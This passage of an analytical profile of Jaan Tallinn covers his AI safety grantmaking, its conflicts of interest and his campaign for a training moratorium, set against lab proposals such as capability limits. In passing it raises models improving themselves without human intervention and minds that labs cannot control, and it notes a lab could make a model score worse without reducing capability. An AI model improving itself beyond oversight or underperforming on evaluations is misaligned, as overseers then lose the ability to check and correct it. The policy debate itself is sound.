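The company has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier labs, in which rivals help check each other for security risks before a model's release. Tallinn will provide at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute.

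### A thousand to one

By Tallinn's 2026 figures, yearly spending is about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety. The $51 million he gave in 2024 is equal to at least 5% of that safety spending, or about one dollar for every $20,000 spent on infrastructure.

The estimate is very loose. Data centres also serve people who use existing models, so not all of the trillion goes towards making AI more capable. The safety total depends on whether it includes the labs' own safety teams, computer security and research that makes a product both safer and more useful. Even if only a fifth of infrastructure spending counts as capability spending, and a broader definition puts safety at $2 billion, capability spending would still be a hundred times as large.

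The ratio also doesn't measure how much money safety research needs. A few hundred good researchers might matter more than another $1 billion, and nobody has shown that equal spending would be enough. Tallinn could do little to change the ratio on his own. If he sold $1 billion of Anthropic shares and spent all of it on safety in a single year, the ratio would only fall from a thousand to one to five hundred to one.

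### Few donors, and evaluators from the same field

Organisations that depend on one or two donors may avoid work those donors dislike, and can collapse if the donors lose interest. Tallinn noted part of this problem in 2025, writing that money from the fund was getting "ridiculously contested". The fund responded with matching pledges, which pay out only when an organisation raises money from others. Organisations choose their own matching rate, and the software ranks them higher for accepting a pledge.

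Matching pledges made up about 28% of the money recommended in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose to receive 25 cents for every dollar it raised elsewhere, so it needed $2.78 million from others to claim its full $696,000. Yudkowsky's institute had to raise $1.39 million elsewhere to claim the same amount from its pledge. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund also recommended grants for other donors to make, beyond what Tallinn was paying for.

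These measures encourage organisations to look for other donors but do not bring any new ones into the field. Moskovitz's arrival helps less than one would expect from the $29 million, because he was already one of the largest funders of AI safety. Two of the field's biggest donors now give through the same round and use the same recommenders.

Those recommenders often work in the field they are judging. Two of the twelve in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead Yudkowsky's institute, which was among the biggest recipients. In a 2021 round, recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest and could not direct money to organisations where they had one, though other recommenders could. The 2025 figures look consistent with such a rule, since only $46,000 of the institute's $1.61 million came from the Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares sat, and the rest came from the Freedom Track. But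 such a rule cannot remove the influence of friendship and shared assumptions. Three of the twelve also stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them for conflicts.

In 2026 the company created another possible conflict of interest by asking nine organisations it had funded or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of them, including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, which both received money in that year's round. People working on similar projects are well placed to spot dangers but may also be competing for the same money. Their opinions do not bind the company, although it at first mistakenly told recommenders that the panel could veto grants.

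As further safeguards, the fund changes its recommenders regularly, marks grants that some of them publicly oppose, and lets them publish their own ratings. These measures don't limit Tallinn himself, who can still make grants that the S-Process did not endorse.

### A fortune tied to Anthropic

Tallinn's shares in Anthropic could pay for far more grants than he has made so far, but they also make his future giving depend on the company's success. A fall in the share price like November's could seriously affect organisations that apply for new money every year, and Tallinn's grantees could also lose funding if his own campaign for a halt to training succeeded. The link also has an advantage, because if AI advances quickly and Anthropic prospers, Tallinn will have more to spend just when safety work is most urgent.

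His earlier giving does not seem to have depended on Anthropic, since he tied his pledge to ether and gave $51 million in the year before the company's shares were worth anything close to their present price. The 2026 round also recommended up to $492,000 of his money for one of the company's critics, the Center for AI Safety, which published November's statement against it. METR is a more delicate case, because it tests Anthropic's models and stands to receive up to $2.2 million from Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder. The recommenders act as intermediaries between him and METR, but favorable test results for Anthropic could still make him richer.

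Tallinn has had little time since the listing to prove his claim that he can do good by giving up profits. At his 2024 rate, he would need about 20 years to give away even $1 billion of his stake, so he would have to give much faster to prove the claim.

### What the grants achieved

The money has clearly paid for forecasts, tests of AI models, journalism, campaigns and many researchers' salaries. It is much harder to tell whether it has made extinction less likely. The fund publishes the size and purpose of each grant, but the purpose is usually "general support". Such grants let organisations change their plans, but make it difficult to connect a particular grant with a result.

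*AI 2027* shows why it is hard to tell whether a grant has reduced the risk. The fund recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in its 2024 round, before the group published the scenario. One would have to know whether the group would have found the money elsewhere, whether the scenario changed any decisions, and whether those decisions made AI safer. A vivid account of a race could also persuade a government to develop AI faster.

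Tallinn seems to accept this. In a discussion of his 2021 giving, he appears to have written that negative side effects could spoil the expected value of "pretty much all longtermist interventions" (projects intended to improve the far future), because such projects often aim at effects several causal steps away. Much of his AI safety funding fits that description, so its effect on the risk of extinction could be large, negligible or even negative.

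## What does he want governments and AI companies to do?

Tallinn wants governments to stop frontier labs from training more powerful models. In 2023 he asked for a six-month halt, but by December 2026 he was asking for one with no announced end.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The pause would not have covered other AI development, so labs could have kept selling their existing models and making them safer.

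Tallinn signed the open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. They also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, audits, tracking of large collections of computing hardware, and liability for harm.

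Tallinn explained to The Cognitive Revolution why he worried about labs training models as well as releasing them. In the 1980s, programmers built AI systems from rules supplied by experts, and anyone could read the rules. He called today's method "summon and tame", because a lab spends hundreds of millions of dollars summoning a mind it cannot control, and only then tries to tame it. This works while the mind is weak. If a model could be dangerous before anyone has tested it, a rule that applies only at release comes too late. This is the argument for limiting large training runs, which he was calling for by 2023.

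Tallinn hoped a pause would show the labs that society considered their experiments reckless, and so give them a reason to find more responsible methods. No pause followed, and Musk had already incorporated xAI when he signed the call for a pause.

Three years later, Tallinn told Manifold that the Institute had debated the length internally and chose six months partly to make it obvious that no pause is feasible without government. The reasoning is sound, since labs that refuse a short halt are unlikely to volunteer for a long one. The halt might even have disrupted OpenAI little, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Tallinn gave this explanation after he knew how the labs had responded, but the letter's appeal to governments suggests that the Institute had expected them to refuse.

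Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, argued that the letter fed hype about imaginary superminds and drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. The letter's longer list of rules partly meets this objection, because audits and liability would apply to present harms too. But the critics were right about the main request, since a pause in training would have done nothing about models already in use.

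Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. Six months was too short to solve the problem that worried both men. Tallinn's later explanation is a fair reply, since a demonstration that governments are needed does not have to last long. But his current position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the letter's.

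### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The pause letter had a time limit, which a lab could wait out. The statement replaced it with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, which put the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. Both conditions are vague. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that they might never reach consensus, and the statement did not specify which public would have to agree or how to measure its support.

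It also has a gap, given Tallinn's "summon and tame" argument. If a lab finds out what a model can do only after training it, the lab can start a training run sincerely believing that the model will fall short of superintelligence, and be wrong. A ban on training avoids this problem because inspectors can enforce it without predicting what the next model will be able to do.

### The training moratorium

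Tallinn called for such a ban in his BBC interview in December 2026. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on further training because models could begin to improve themselves without human intervention. People could keep using existing models while preparing to take the next steps more cautiously. He had made a similar point to Manifold in April, saying that in a good future humanity would "slow down a lot" and adopt the tools it already has.

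Dina quotes Tallinn as saying of the loop of recursive self-improvement, "That process needs to stop." Unlike blocking a release, a moratorium would break the loop at the point where research turns into a new model.

Research could continue during the moratorium. Existing models could go on designing chips and inventing better training methods, and labs could save up the results. When the moratorium ended, the next model might be a much bigger jump than it would have been without one. So the benefit depends heavily on whether people use the time to make AI safer, or governments also restrict how labs use existing models.

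A moratorium would also delay whatever good AI could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This loss is real, but it has a rough upper limit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Even if new models would prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year halt would save more of the people now alive than it let die if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who shares Tallinn's fears will consider that a low threshold, but a halt that merely postponed the danger by a year would not meet it.

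### What the labs' leaders propose instead

Amodei wants labs to slow down without stopping. In the same September essay, he wrote that they must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that progress "will still seem fast". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

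The speed limit targets the same loop as Tallinn's moratorium, but training could continue below the limit, so somebody would have to measure how fast AI was improving. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) notes that Amodei did not call for an outright moratorium, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the federal government to adopt training pauses.

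Anthropic has also imposed a six-week delay on itself, and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's safety and security work by January. Johnson describes this as a delay to a model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay. The difference matters greatly for Tallinn's purposes because only a training delay slows the loop. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

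OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed in late November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It rises and falls with a quantity called loss, which labs track during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training.

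Dina reports three objections from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a lab rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as coding. A lab could also manipulate the figure, making a model score worse without making it less capable. And if only loss were capped, labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. He gives the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with about 0.902, but o3 was much stronger at mathematics and programming.

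Kaplan's objections strengthen the case for a complete halt, because a halt requires only a way to tell whether a lab is training a model, not a measure of how capable the model is.

### What counts as training, and who checks

Even defining the moratorium is difficult. If it covered only pretraining, labs would turn to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. If it covered every change to a model, companies could not retrain models already in use to fix security flaws or remove dangerous behaviour. A workable rule would need a threshold that allowed small updates and forbade large ones.

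Computing power is the obvious thing to cap, but it has become a poor guide to a model's risk. Dina reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which is five times the outside estimates of around 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. In 2023 Tallinn estimated the risk at about 7% for each tenfold increase in computing power. On that estimate, a fivefold increase, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 5), would add about 5%. Yet the 2026 models can do far more than GPT-4 could. Labs keep getting more out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap grows weaker every year.

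Frontier training needs large data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips and watch the buildings. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the labs' records and staff. The prize Tallinn is helping to fund for inspections between labs could develop some of this expertise, although its purpose is to find security risks before a release.

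Tallinn has addressed what should happen to existing models and who must act. He thinks only governents can enforce a halt, and that they must coordinate internationally. Daily Baltic's account of his December proposal gives no threshold, inspection method or end date. The halt could end when the two conditions in the superintelligence statement are met, but he would have to say whether he intends that.

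A moratorium would also protect the companies that are already ahead, because they could keep selling their models while newcomers could not train competing ones. Critics have long suspected that big developers want regulation for this reason. Tallinn's motive is different, but the moratorium would still have this effect. Governments could reduce it by letting newcomers train models up to the level of those already on sale, but then inspectors would again have to measure capability. Other critics ask why the industry cannot regulate itself. Tallinn's answer is that a lab that stops alone merely drops out of the race.

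### China, cloning and the bomb

Tallinn told Manifold that people should not assume coordination with China is impossible, because Chinese officials at least say they are open to it. He expects the usual objection to any American halt, which is that China would carry on. Hsu had just returned from meeting AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen. He had found them less convinced than Americans that AI will soon match people at everything, but used to the idea that the government can restrain companies. Hsu thought China might therefore find it easier to stop its labs once its leaders believed in the danger, and Tallinn agreed.

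This is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not show that negotiations would succeed. If the United States halted alone, it would lose its lead once Chinese labs caught up. An agreement would need enough inspection that neither side had to rely on the other's word. Tallinn thinks the main obstacle arises before any talks begin, because people who could talk to China still dismiss AI as "some piece of nerd math". That may be changing. According to Daily Baltic, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has warned that AI risks could be catastrophic and that keeping control will require cooperation with China.

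One of his two precedents for restraint is human cloning, which he calls an easier case in some ways. Many countries banned it without waiting for a world government. But no country expected to lose a war or an industry by abstaining, and a cloned child would have taken some 20 years to become useful. The US Congress has never passed a general ban, which suggests that weak demand and public disgust did much to prevent cloning. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and companies worth more than $1 trillion depend on it. Cloning shows that a technology can fail to spread even when it looks profitable, but it provides little evidence about how to stop one that is already widespread.

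Nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI. Tallinn recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard thought the world was headed for grief, and says it muddled through thanks to deliberate effort. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but decades later only nine did. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, much as they could track advanced chips. However, Tallinn wants those leading the AI race to stop, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly stopped other countries from joining the nuclear race. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the world's stockpile went on growing until the mid-1980s.

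A closer parallel, which he did not mention, is the ban on nuclear tests. Countries kept the weapons they had but gave up a step they needed to develop new ones. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 never came into force, yet in the quarter-century after 1998 only North Korea carried out a test explosion. That is encouraging for a moratorium that leaves existing models in use. But no instrument can detect a training run from another continent, the way seismometers can detect a nuclear test. The nuclear powers also had thousands of warheads when they stopped testing and felt little need for better ones, while AI labs think the next model could be worth more than all the earlier ones.

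### From academics to voters

Tallinn has changed his mind about whom to persuade. When he began, about 17 years before the April interview, he supported the few small groups that worked on AI risk and tried to make the subject respectable, especially in universities. Later he talked to legislators, directly or through the Future of Life Institute, and pushed for rules like those that stop other industries from harming the public. He told Manifold that this "really hasn't gone far with this US administration". He now wants to build popular demand for rules to make it easier for politicians to act.

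Tallinn sees it as a problem that people dislike AI without thinking about it much. He says people in the West typically call AI bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad. He thinks strong enough conviction among either the public or the elite would probably be sufficient, though both would be better. One method he favours is demonstrating what AI can do. He considers OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, a net benefit despite its dangers because it lets people see the latest models' abilities.

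Tallinn thinks campaigners who are worried about extinction should say so, while admitting that AI's other problems are real. Some of his colleagues have proposed campaigning on jobs instead, which worry far more people, in the hope that rules against familiar harms would also reduce the larger risk. Tallinn argues that society could solve the familiar problems and still not be safe. This is plausible, since a government could compensate every worker who loses a job to AI without stopping any training runs.

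But he will need allies who do not share his main fear. He says that people in AI safety tend to be unlike the average person and that the coalition should be broader. His grants already reflect this better than his slogan, "no self-sustaining AI, please", because they also fund work on privacy, monopolies and sharing AI's benefits.

Talking openly about extinction also exposes Tallinn to accusations of exaggeration. If several years pass without a catastrophe, many people will remember a failed prediction and forget that he made it conditional on governments doing nothing. But a milder message might not help much. Amodei complains that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators merely for advocating what he considers well-designed regulation.

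### What governments have done

In December Tallinn said that governments had become more aware of the risks but had done little about them, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). He praised the blocking of an Anthropic model, most likely Mythos 5, though the reports of his interview do not name it.

In June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5, for all customers (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). By 1 July it had cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable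 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

If this is the step Tallinn meant, it is a limited precedent for what he wants. The government acted within days and the company obeyed. But the block lasted less than three weeks and concerned cyberattacks. It restricted who could use a finished model but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

In Britain, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He appeared on the same BBC programme as Tallinn on 6 December, though he was not necessarily answering him. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a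 law. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and said much of the race is between the United States and China.

Reynolds has a point about a law that Britain passes alone, because a lab could decide that the British market was not worth the trouble. His argument is much weaker against an international moratorium, because existing models would stay available and no country would get newer ones that Britain lacked. His argument is even a reason to seek a moratorium. But if every country waits for the others, governments end up in the same trap as the labs. Tallinn's hope that the rest of the world will use its bargaining power depends on countries like Britain acting together.

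Some British politicians want to go further. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), his committee found that the country's approach lacks, among other things, controls on training and a power to stop. These are much closer to Tallinn's demands than anything the government has accepted. Constantin adds, citing The Guardian, that officials fear Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. The institute needs that access to test how dangerous the models are, so the government is reluctant to regulate the companies that provide it.
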